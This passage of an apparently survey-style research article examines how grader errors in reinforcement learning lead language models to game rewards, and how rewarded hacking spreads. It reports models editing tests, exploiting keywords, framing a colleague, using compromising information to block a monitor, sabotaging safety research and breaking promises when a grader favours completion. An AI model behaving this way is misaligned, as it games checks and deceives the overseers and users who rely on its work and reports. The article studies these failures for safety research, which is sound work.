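| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Begin with the word, then reason mostly correctly | Plateau |
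| Accepts anything containing "python" | Write code and invent its output | Collapse |

The grader that rejected English began with a false-negative rate near 100%, but training still recovered. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify the answers. Once a model could get past the filter, it could earn reward for a correct sum. If the grader had instead rejected every answer in some subject, the model could have learned nothing from that subject.

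The false positives did more damage. When the grader accepted near misses, its false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Nearly every attempt earned the same reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled. Accuracy didn't fall, because approximate arithmetic is compatible with correct arithmetic. According to Gupta and Joshi, the "Certainly" run levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader, and the "python" run ended at 0.6%.

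Neither keyword has anything to do with whether a sum is right. Egashira and colleagues found that the difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. They measured this with what they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the attempts that contain the trigger, calculated with the true grader. It is positive if those attempts are right more often than others, and negative if they are right less often.

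They repeated the experiment with three-token phrases as triggers, using one training run per phrase. Common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage could still spread, because training was already strengthening the correct attempts that contained them. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage became rarer and did no harm.

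This last result differs from the cheating example, where a rare and harmful behaviour always eventually dominates. The formula doesn't account for the limited number of attempts sampled in training. If cheating is rare enough and honest work improves quickly, the cheating may disappear before training has had much chance to strengthen it.

In another test, the researchers halved the range of near misses the grader accepted, allowing only those that were too high or only those that were too low. This grader made strictly fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. A plausible reason is that errors on one side push every estimate in the same direction. A developer who chose between the two graders by their initial error rates would have picked the worse one.

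They also tried using the exact grader on some of the training steps. When they used it on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### What happened with ordinary graders

In several of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, nobody planted the errors. In one, the grader was a language model that tended to accept answers with a reasoning-style opening, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems with a pass-or-fail judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly to empty outputs. These resemble the "python" case, because an empty output can't contain a correct solution.

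Test suites with too few tests were less harmful. Zhang trained a model on the Python exercises with leaky tests, where extra tests had rejected so many programs. The leaks raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on unseen problems by only 0.20, and the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps. The model evidently found no general way to write bugs that the tests would miss.

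An error can be systematic without giving the model anything to exploit. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model had produced. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Such errors are worse than random noise in one respect, because the reward strengthens mistakes that the model is already prone to make. But each wrong answer applies to only one question, so the model can't learn a trick that works across questions.

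A model's existing tendencies also affect whether it finds an exploit. Khalifa and colleagues ran RL on models that could overwrite the tests. They first trained six of the models on examples from another model, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 RL steps, and their true reward collapsed. Of eight models without this initial training, two learned to hack, and their true reward levelled off. Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all even after the initial training.

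All these results concern the rewarded task itself; whether the misbehaviour spreads to other situations is a separate matter.

### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and a developer knows how often they occur, arithmetic can undo their average effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes two ways to do this. The first, called backward correction, replaces the grader's reward $\tilde{R}$ with

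$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.20$, an accepted attempt now gets 1.267 and a refused one gets −0.067. The average for right attempts is $0.8 \times 1.267 - 0.2 \times 0.067 = 1$, and for wrong ones it is 0, as with a perfect grader. When the gap $1 - a - b$ is small, however, dividing by it makes the individual rewards very large and training unstable.

If a developer corrects the rewards before GRPO normalises them within the group, the normalisation cancels the correction. The researchers therefore insert the corrected values after normalisation.

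The second method, forward correction, requires only the false-negative rate, $b$. It multiplies the update for an accepted attempt by $b$ and for a refused one by $b - 1$, so 0.2 and −0.8 here. The average update is then zero for right attempts ($0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$) and −0.75 for wrong ones. Lowering the probability of wrong attempts raises that of right ones, so the average direction is correct. To estimate $b$ during training, the researchers use a small language model to recheck a random sample of refused answers, so the estimate depends on how reliable that model is.

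According to Gupta and Joshi, forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the grader rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real graders, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward. Forward correction failed on wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes, even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

Nobody has tested these methods against a false positive that the model can exploit, but the cheating example shows what to expect. With the correct overall rates, $a = 0.014$ and $b = 0.20$, backward correction raises the average reward for honest success to 1 and the reward for cheating to 1.25, which slightly widens the advantage cheating already had. The correction treats all accepted attempts alike, so it can't separate honest successes from cheats.

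### Improvement on random rewards

If a coin toss decides each reward, the gap is zero and the formula predicts no systematic learning. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), reported an exception. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

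Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause was clipping, a limit on how much one update can raise the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so with a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while one at 1% can gain only 0.2. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in the style of computer code.

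Another explanation, offered by *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculations that couldn't have been in the training data, correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards produced small and unstable gains or none. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

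Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue against both explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a useful signal, and they also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Clipping makes a model's output less varied, but they find that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They suggest that stronger models benefit because fewer of their attempts are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

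The most recent account, *Probe with Participation Trophies* by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), tests that suggestion directly. They took two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its main training on mostly web text and one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more selective and task-focused data. They then trained both versions on the same recorded attempts with the same random rewards, repeating this 16 times for each source of attempts.

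The earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points from its own attempts and 2.9 from the later version's. The later version gained an average of 4.5 points from the earlier version's attempts and 13.7 from its own. The number of wrong attempts that received a reward was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference in gains. In one run, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, far more than its average gain.

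In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every evaluation. They conclude that the model already had abilities it wasn't using, and that training on its own attempts in the right context can sometimes bring them out. Their arithmetic problems were synthetic, so memorised answers can't fully explain the results. But the later version had just trained on more task-focused data, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with this kind of problem.

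Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved, partly because the studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping. A better benchmark score doesn't show that the grader works. A comparison run with random rewards, on more than one family of models and on problems newer than the models, would show how much of the improvement depends on the grader.

### Why a small average error is no guarantee

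Researchers had described the pattern in the cheating example before RL on checkable answers became common. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that a stand-in for the true reward can be hacked if the two aren't equivalent. In the same year, Gao and colleagues found that a model trained against a learned reward model eventually overoptimises, meaning that the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. Honest success in the example also begins to fall after $s = 5.6$.

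*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) examines how accurate a reward model has to be to rule this out. Lukas, a co-author, explains in a summary of the work that RL can move a model towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where a large error hardly affects the average error measured on that data. The researchers call the result an error-regret mismatch, where the reward model has a low average error but the behaviour that scores best under it has high regret. Regret measures how far the behaviour's true reward falls short of the best achievable, from 0 for the best possible behaviour to 1 for the worst.

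They call a set of training data safe if every reward model with an average error below $\epsilon$ on that data leads to behaviour with regret below a chosen limit $L$. If the data covers every possible response, some small enough $\epsilon$ always makes it safe. For a single prompt with a single response, their condition reduces to roughly

$$\epsilon < \frac{D_{\min} \times L}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest response in the data. If that is one in a million and the limit on regret is 0.1, the average error has to be below about 0.00000007. The general bound is tight to within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so a better proof can't relax it much.

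For any realistic error, the result is the reverse. If a bad behaviour makes up less than a share $\epsilon$ of the data, a reward model can overrate it enormously and still have an average error below $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a hundred bad behaviours that don't overlap are enough to make every data set unsafe, because they can't each make up more than 1% of the data. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that answers dangerous requests with every space replaced by a cat emoji. Such answers would rarely appear in the training data, so the reward model could rate them highly by mistake. Penalties for moving away from the starting model don't remove the problem in general.

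The cheating example fits this analysis. The grader's average error at the start is 0.07, of which 0.06 comes from giving honest success too little reward and 0.01 from rewarding cheating. Yet cheating every time gets the highest reward and has a regret of 1.

These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with a low average error can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Lukas says that deep learning often does better than the worst case. The results also assume that RL finds the highest-scoring behaviour, whereas real training stops earlier. The theorems therefore don't show that a particular reward model will fail, only that a low error on the training data doesn't prove it is safe.

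### Where the optimistic and pessimistic results agree

Egashira and colleagues flipped rewards at random and mostly found the same delay as Rad and colleagues. Plesner and colleagues replaced their random noise with real judging models. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871, close to the clean run's 0.900. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. This pattern looks like overoptimisation, but each judge had only one run, and the researchers didn't establish whether the model was exploiting a particular weakness.

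Most of the results are consistent with training going wrong when the model can produce some undesired behaviour that earns more reward than an honest attempt. Random errors can't cause this while the gap is positive, because every kind of wrong attempt earns the same average reward, $a$, and right attempts earn more. An error tied to a keyword, an empty answer or an editable test file can cause it even if the overall error rate is very low. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B under random flips and the gains from random rewards don't fit this pattern, so it can help in choosing which errors to look for first but isn't a complete theory.

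The effect of a reward error also depends on how long training continues. In the cheating example, a developer who stopped at $s = 5$ would have a model that succeeds honestly 88% of the time, and could reasonably call the grader good enough. By $s = 30$, the same grader would have produced a model that almost always cheats. A grader that worked for a short run therefore needs checking again before a longer one.

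The evidence for all this is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, few trained models larger than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The experiments that isolate particular errors used even smaller models and simpler tasks. They show which kinds of error can change behaviour, but audits are needed to measure how often those errors occur in real training tasks.

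Researchers still disagree about whether developers should mainly avoid false positives or maximise the gap. Plesner and colleagues tried unequal error rates, but their method can't show which rule is better because it applies one random decision to all the right attempts in a group and another to all the wrong ones. Swapping the two error rates then leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of formatting penalties. The results on exploitable errors suggest that both rules are too coarse. Zhang's leaky tests accepted a lot of wrong code with almost no effect on accuracy, while a judge that accepts empty answers can ruin a model within 200 steps.

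## Judging what a model learns when misbehaviour is rewarded

The experiments with planted errors measured how models behaved on the training task. A model that learns to cheat on that task may cheat only on similar tasks, or it may cheat in any setting that appears to be scored. It may also begin to deceive and sabotage in situations unrelated to scoring. To test how far the misbehaviour spreads, researchers deliberately reward it and then test the trained model in unrelated settings. They need to compare it with the same model trained on tasks without the loopholes, because RL can change a model's behaviour even without them.

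### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

The worry began with models trained by imitation rather than RL. In 2025, Betley, Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, the model then gave dangerous advice and expressed extremist views in reply to unrelated questions. The researchers called this broad change emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class. The code was insecure in both cases, so the change seems to depend on what writing the code implied about the writer.

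In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then tested whether RL could have the same effect. They used exploitable coding environments from the company's own training and made sure that the model knew about the exploits. In one version, the instructions for each task described the exploits. In the other, the instructions didn't mention them, but the model had first trained on synthetic documents that explained them, such as invented news articles and research papers. This technique, synthetic document fine-tuning, gives a model beliefs without stating them in its prompt.

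Once the model had learned to hack, it also misbehaved on unrelated tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that it pretended to be aligned, sabotaged research on AI safety and reasoned about harmful goals. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) notes that Anthropic found no such change after training on the documents alone, so the misbehaviour came with the RL. Hacking wasn't sufficient to cause it either, since models trained under a prompt calling hacking acceptable still hacked but didn't show the wider misbehaviour.

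### Repeating the experiment on open models

Outside researchers don't have Claude's parameters or the details of Anthropic's training tasks, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on programming-contest problems with three working exploits. In the prompted version, the instructions described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most settings. For comparison, they ran the same RL with the exploits disabled.

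Their misalignment score is the average of six tests. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by fabricating evidence against a human colleague. In another, it can use compromising information to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. These are some of the runs that learned to hack:

| How the model knew the exploits | Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague |
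|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Task instructions | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% |
| Synthetic documents | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Synthetic documents | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Synthetic documents | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Both | Olmo 7B, second run | 14.8% | 71% |

The highest scores come mostly from one scenario. In the run where the model framed its colleague 65% of the time, that scenario alone contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points. The same model gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions that Betley and colleagues had used. Its behaviour had changed much more in situations where it could gain influence by deceiving people than in general conversation.

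Olmo 7B drifted slightly towards misalignment even in comparison runs with the exploits disabled, so its high misalignment scores are less clearly an effect of hacking than those of Olmo 32B. The synthetic documents alone raised the scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any RL, contrary to Anthropic's result. The researchers usually hand-picked the checkpoint at which hacking had just peaked. They describe their result as consistent hacking with inconsistent misalignment. With a high KL penalty, models more often hacked without mentioning it in their chain of thought, and the researchers suspect that a hack the model never reasons about changes its character less.

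Jose and Stastny, of Redwood Research, obtained a steadier effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They took 103 coding problems, made the tests incorrect, described the available hacks in the instructions, and trained the model for 24 steps. The control was a patched version of the environment. They then measured ten kinds of misbehaviour. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor over 101 scenarios, which ranged well beyond coding, and the other two were the colleague and monitoring scenarios.

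Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. The comparison is useful because the runs used the same model and differed only in the behaviour it learned. The result also shows that broad effects did not stop in 2025.

### A model that misbehaves when it can see a grader

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported a different pattern in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a version of Claude Opus on the worst training environments they could find and named it Hacker Opus. Astral Codex Ten describes dozens of examples of it hacking, cheating and gaming benchmarks, including in a simulation of the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that July.

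On tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with violent plots and turned down invitations to escape its developers' control. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and placing a clearly visible grader in its environment.

The request and the harm could be the same with or without a visible grader, so Hacker Opus could evidently still recognise harmful requests. The prospect of a score changed its behaviour. Anyone who tested it only with ordinary harmful requests would have judged it safe. The blog describes this pattern but gives no rates, so it doesn't show how reliably a visible grader produced the harmful behaviour.

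*Astral Codex Ten* calls the result surprising and potentially very good news, since the damage would be limited to situations that look like tests. Developers use this kind of RL because skills learned on graded tasks carry over to ordinary work, so bad habits might have carried over too. Another difficulty is that ordinary work often looks like a graded task. Software projects come with tests, and a company that deploys an agent may well monitor it and check its output.

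### When rewards contradict a model's character training

Developers also train models to follow a consistent character, often set out in a written constitution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether this training holds when later rewards contradict it. They gave gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open models, a constitution with five rules. The three serious rules were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were to prefer certain cheeses and to favour America. The original model had neither preference, so the researchers could easily see whether the training had worked.

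The models were taught the rules with synthetic documents, then with example answers, and finally with 60 steps of RL in which a Claude model judged whether answers followed the constitution. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. They also answered fewer harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems than the original model did.

The researchers then rewarded that failing. During training, they gave the model each harmful request in both a mathematical and a plain form, rewarding it for answering the mathematical version fully and penalising it for answering the plain one. On new requests in mathematical form, the original model's share of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they gave harmful answers about as often as the original model.

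Rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed this further, to 65% after 120 steps, but didn't stop it. The delay was about as long in models that had learned a constitution without the rule against harm, so that rule didn't cause it. It could be a side effect of the extra training.

The original model's new behaviour spread somewhat to harmful requests written as code, but hardly at all to those in plain language. This shows that a model can learn to break a rule in one recognisable setting and follow it in another if the rewards differ between them. It offers little reassurance about accidental errors, because the training penalised answers to plain-language requests.

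Character training did change how the models reasoned. 92% of their harmful answers included an argument that their rules didn't apply, for example because a weapon was small. The original model produced such an argument in only 34% of cases and often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. The character-trained models had evidently retained the rules but learned to interpret them narrowly enough to earn the reward.

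In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models in coding environments they could exploit. They then measured hacking on new programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a hack could pass. The original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. Character-trained models also learned to hack, and mixing in questions about the constitution as about a quarter of each training step did not reduce the hacking. Some of these questions were about gaming a measure, but they were single questions in conversation, while the hacking took place over many steps with tools.

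After the same RL, the character-trained models hacked about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by its expressions of gratitude. Character training therefore still had some effect on tasks unlike those that had rewarded hacking.

Khursheed and colleagues found little of the broad change reported in 2025. Egregious misalignment of the kind Betley and colleagues described stayed near zero. Hacking training made all the models slightly more likely to take harmful actions in simulated workplace scenarios. It also made one of the character-trained models lie more about factual questions, but so did RL on bug-fixing tasks that the researchers had not deliberately made hackable. Without that comparison, they could easily have blamed the hacking for the increase in lying.

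The study used one small model to compare a constitution that gave no reasons for its rules with one that appealed to its own authority and one that derived the rules from American interests. The reasons made little difference, but each constitution had only one training run, so only a large difference would have stood out.

### Measuring reward-seeking

None of these experiments directly measures whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. This is hard to measure because a model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. The chain of thought offers some clues, but a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down.

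Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, define reward-seeking by what happens when those beliefs change. They make two copies of a model. One trains on synthetic documents describing a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. The other trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same tasks with no mention of style. The measure is

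$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is how often the model's work shows feature $f$. In the first copy, the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other party $D$ doesn't; in the second, their preferences are swapped. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader.

The opposing party is necessary because, when the researchers changed only one party's preference at a time in early trials, models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that adopts the grader's favourite style because it has inferred that users like it too is not seeking reward. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because models often recognised such prompts as tests and gave the answer they predicted an evaluator would want.

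To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure was right about all three. On three other sets of tasks, it was wrong about the user-pleasing version, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence about a model than a change in its gap during training.

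They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and three matters of style, the grader gap grew from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The grader gap clearly grew on two of the four main task sets, but results were mixed on the other two.

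Style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete the coding task only with that tool. In one set of documents, the grader wanted the task completed at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
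|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A percentage can't rise much once it is near 100, so the researchers compare styles in log-odds, the logarithm of how often something happens divided by how often it doesn't. On that scale, the promise-breaking gap grows from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late checkpoint also broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents. It became honest when it learned that the grader wanted honesty, which suggests that its good conduct depended on the reward it expected. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

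Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward. But training a model to hack can increase its reward-seeking. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack had an average grader gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. In Kimi K2.5, which had internalised hacking less strongly, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

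The o3 run, however, was not compared with a run whose rewards were more accurate, so the increase may have come from faulty rewards or from RL in general. Højmark and colleagues expect RL in general to contribute, since working out what a grader rewards helps a model earn reward under almost any grader. If they are right, fixing grading errors would remove many chances to earn reward by hacking but would leave some of the incentive to seek reward.

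### The same reward can have opposite effects

Whether a model learns to harm someone for reward also depends on how the task presents that person. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 chat models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. Half of the users responded well to balanced advice, and the other half wanted approval for something harmful. A judging model rewarded responses according to its estimate of each user's satisfaction.

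The researchers scored the responses for harmfulness and subtracted the average score for ordinary users from the average for vulnerable users. A model that learned to exploit only vulnerable users would have a large gap between the two averages. They trained each model three times in each environment and compared the largest gap with the model's size. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that larger models always had smaller gaps, and +1 that they always had larger ones.

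| Environment | Harmful behaviour | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Life coach | Encouraging an existing harmful habit | −0.84 |
| General advice | Encouraging a harmful act for the first time | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Echoing the user's politics | +0.72 |

Larger models were therefore safer as life coaches and more dangerous as general advisers, although the two environments rewarded much the same behaviour. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general-advice environment step by step. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The life-coach environment also stated that some users were vulnerable, while the general adviser had to infer this from their writing style. Adding those statements had an uncertain effect, but when the researchers also removed the differences in style, the correlations came close to those for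 the life coach. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they also seem better at noticing implied opportunities to misbehave.

Safety training explained at least part of the protection. Chat models of about 7 billion parameters exploited vulnerable life-coach users very little, but two models of that size without chat and safety training did so about as much as the smallest chat models. Safety training makes harmful responses rare, so RL has few of them to reinforce.

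That protection can fail late in training. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no gap for the first half of training but ended with a larger gap than the two smallest models. Most safety benchmarks failed to predict which models would become harmful. A benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, predicted this well for general advice but not for the life coach.

Responses in this experiment could also score well through safer qualities, such as asking the user questions, and larger models acting as life coaches found more of these safer ways to earn reward. But the users were simulated, and the model that judged responses for reward agreed poorly with a second model. The results are better evidence that the direction can change than that any particular role is safe.

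### Why the results disagree

By the end of 2025, the leading example of rewarded hacking had produced broad bad character. Some of the most detailed work of 2026 found behaviour that stayed close to graded tasks. The studies differ in too many ways to blame any one factor:

| Study | Starting model | What training rewarded | Misbehaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | An Anthropic model | Hacking on Anthropic's coding tasks, with known exploits | Broad |
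| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Hacking on contest problems, with known exploits | Uneven, mostly in one scenario |
| Qi and colleagues | Claude Opus | Hacking in faulty environments | When a grader was visible |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Hacking tests that were wrong, with known exploits | Broad |
| Khursheed and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Hacking in coding environments | Slight |

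The studies may disagree partly because they use different tests. Hacker Opus looks aligned or dangerous depending on whether it can see a grader, so a study that used only general questions would find no wider effect. Golechha et al. would have found very little in Olmo 7B if they had left out the scenario with the colleague. But differences in testing can't explain the results of Jose and Stastny, who found misbehaviour across a wide range of conversations.

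The starting model matters too. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models showed little broad misalignment in either study that used them, except for one version that behaved badly in the monitoring scenario. Golechha and colleagues point out that OpenAI had already post-trained these models. Safety training may have protected them, as it did the life coaches. But Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was also a finished chat model, and it changed a good deal.

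Knowing about the exploits in advance may also affect what the model learns. If the instructions describe a hack and forbid it, a model that uses the hack is also disobeying, and RL reinforces the disobedience too. The evidence is mixed, though. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the synthetic documents with the prompts, they got their most extreme examples of misbehaviour, but average scores were not notably higher, and GPT-OSS 120B's average fell.

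Jose and Stastny come closest to testing whether the effect depends on what the model associates with hacking. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of hacking, even under pressure. But after learning to hack, the models trained on the documents were more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The difference remained when the researchers left out the monitoring scenario, where the documents had already raised misalignment before RL. They suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and bad character instead of replacing it.

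Creating a new association was more successful than changing an existing one. Llama was given documents that described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences. After it then learned to hack, it justified moral choices by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. So a model's associations can determine what else it learns from hacking, and models that link hacking with malice may generalise differently from those that link it with passing tests. However, this result comes from one model in one environment, and nobody has measured these associations across the models in the table.

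Others have tried to explain why misbehaviour would be limited to graded tasks. In *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes, such as an irritating writing style, from plans that a model works out over many steps. On this view, reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use, while plans to cheat appear only when cheating would help. The main evidence is his experience with models that hack benchmarks but have never tried anything similar on him. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, distinguishes two kinds of grader. A model can hack an automatic test but can only flatter a judge who works from a rubric, and it may correctly treat people as being like the judge.

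Findings from other environments suggest that misbehaviour learned on one task extends beyond it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with loopholes. Models that had learned one exploit generally found others more quickly, and a model trained on a cheating model's output cheated more. All four games had something to exploit, so the results fit the view that hacking generalises to other scored tasks better than the view that it corrupts a model's whole character.

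The phrase "visible grader" also needs correcting in light of the o3 results. In one example, while deciding whether to break its promise, the late checkpoint reasoned about how its responses are usually graded, an expectation it had brought from training. If the misbehaviour is confined at all, it is therefore confined to cases where the model believes that someone is scoring it. Models can be wrong about this, and a user can't reliably tell what they believe.

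### From planted loopholes to ordinary training

All the experiments that planted loopholes made misbehaviour an unusually good way to earn reward. Every environment in the hacking experiment by Khursheed and colleagues was exploitable, and Jose and Stastny used tests that honest solutions could not be expected to pass. In ordinary training, a model can earn reward honestly on many tasks, so cheating has less of an advantage. The model also trains on conversation, safety and other tasks at the same time, which might weaken the effect of rewarding misbehaviour or might only teach the model to behave well in those settings.

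The o3 run is closer to ordinary training because nobody trained the model to hack for the experiment. But its checkpoints had received no safety training, so their tendency to break promises can't be used to estimate that of the model OpenAI released. The run also doesn't show how much faulty grading contributed.

These studies show that rewarded hacking can spread beyond the rewarded task, and that a model can still look well behaved on ordinary tests after it has spread. But a developer with a few faulty environments among thousands can't use them to calculate the risk. To make that possible, someone would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks, vary the share of faulty tasks from zero upward, and test each copy both when it expects a grader and when it doesn't.

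## Checking tasks and graders before training

Some training tasks have no honest solution, and some graders accept work that doesn't solve the task. Developers can look for both faults before a wrong score changes the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments where a model can cheat, or can succeed only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

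| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the task honestly | Broken files, missing information, instructions that contradict the tests | Wrong solutions that also pass |
| Grade known-good and known-bad answers | Graders that reject valid work or reward empty work | Answers nobody thought to try |
| Have a strong model look for exploits | Shortcuts within that model's reach | Shortcuts that another model would find |
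| Compare rewards with expert judgement | Errors in typical attempts | Rare errors, and errors that also fool the experts |
| Certify the environment and recheck it after changes | New faults that a repair or update introduces | Whatever the other four checks miss |

### Solving the task honestly

The simplest check is whether the task runs at all. *Train What You Deploy*, a 2026 account of training a coding agent, reports that all 14,601 environments were run before training and 6.9% were invalid. Most of the invalid ones (5.9% of the total) failed a check of their own starting state. A model in such an environment could score zero whatever it did.

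The next check uses a reference solution, usually the repair that the original programmers wrote. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi's developers run the same before-and-after test as the Qwen Team eight times. The repeats expose tests whose results vary a lot by chance, but often miss those that vary only a little. A test that wrongly fails 5% of the time has a 66% chance ($0.95^8$) of passing all eight runs.

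A passing reference solution shows only that one solution passes, and its author may have known things that the instructions leave out. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a task of listing the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", while a reasonable reading of the instructions gave "Sample.app". The reference solution removed the ".app" ending, but the instructions never mentioned this. No system had solved the task before the researchers added the missing rule, and all five they tried solved it afterwards.

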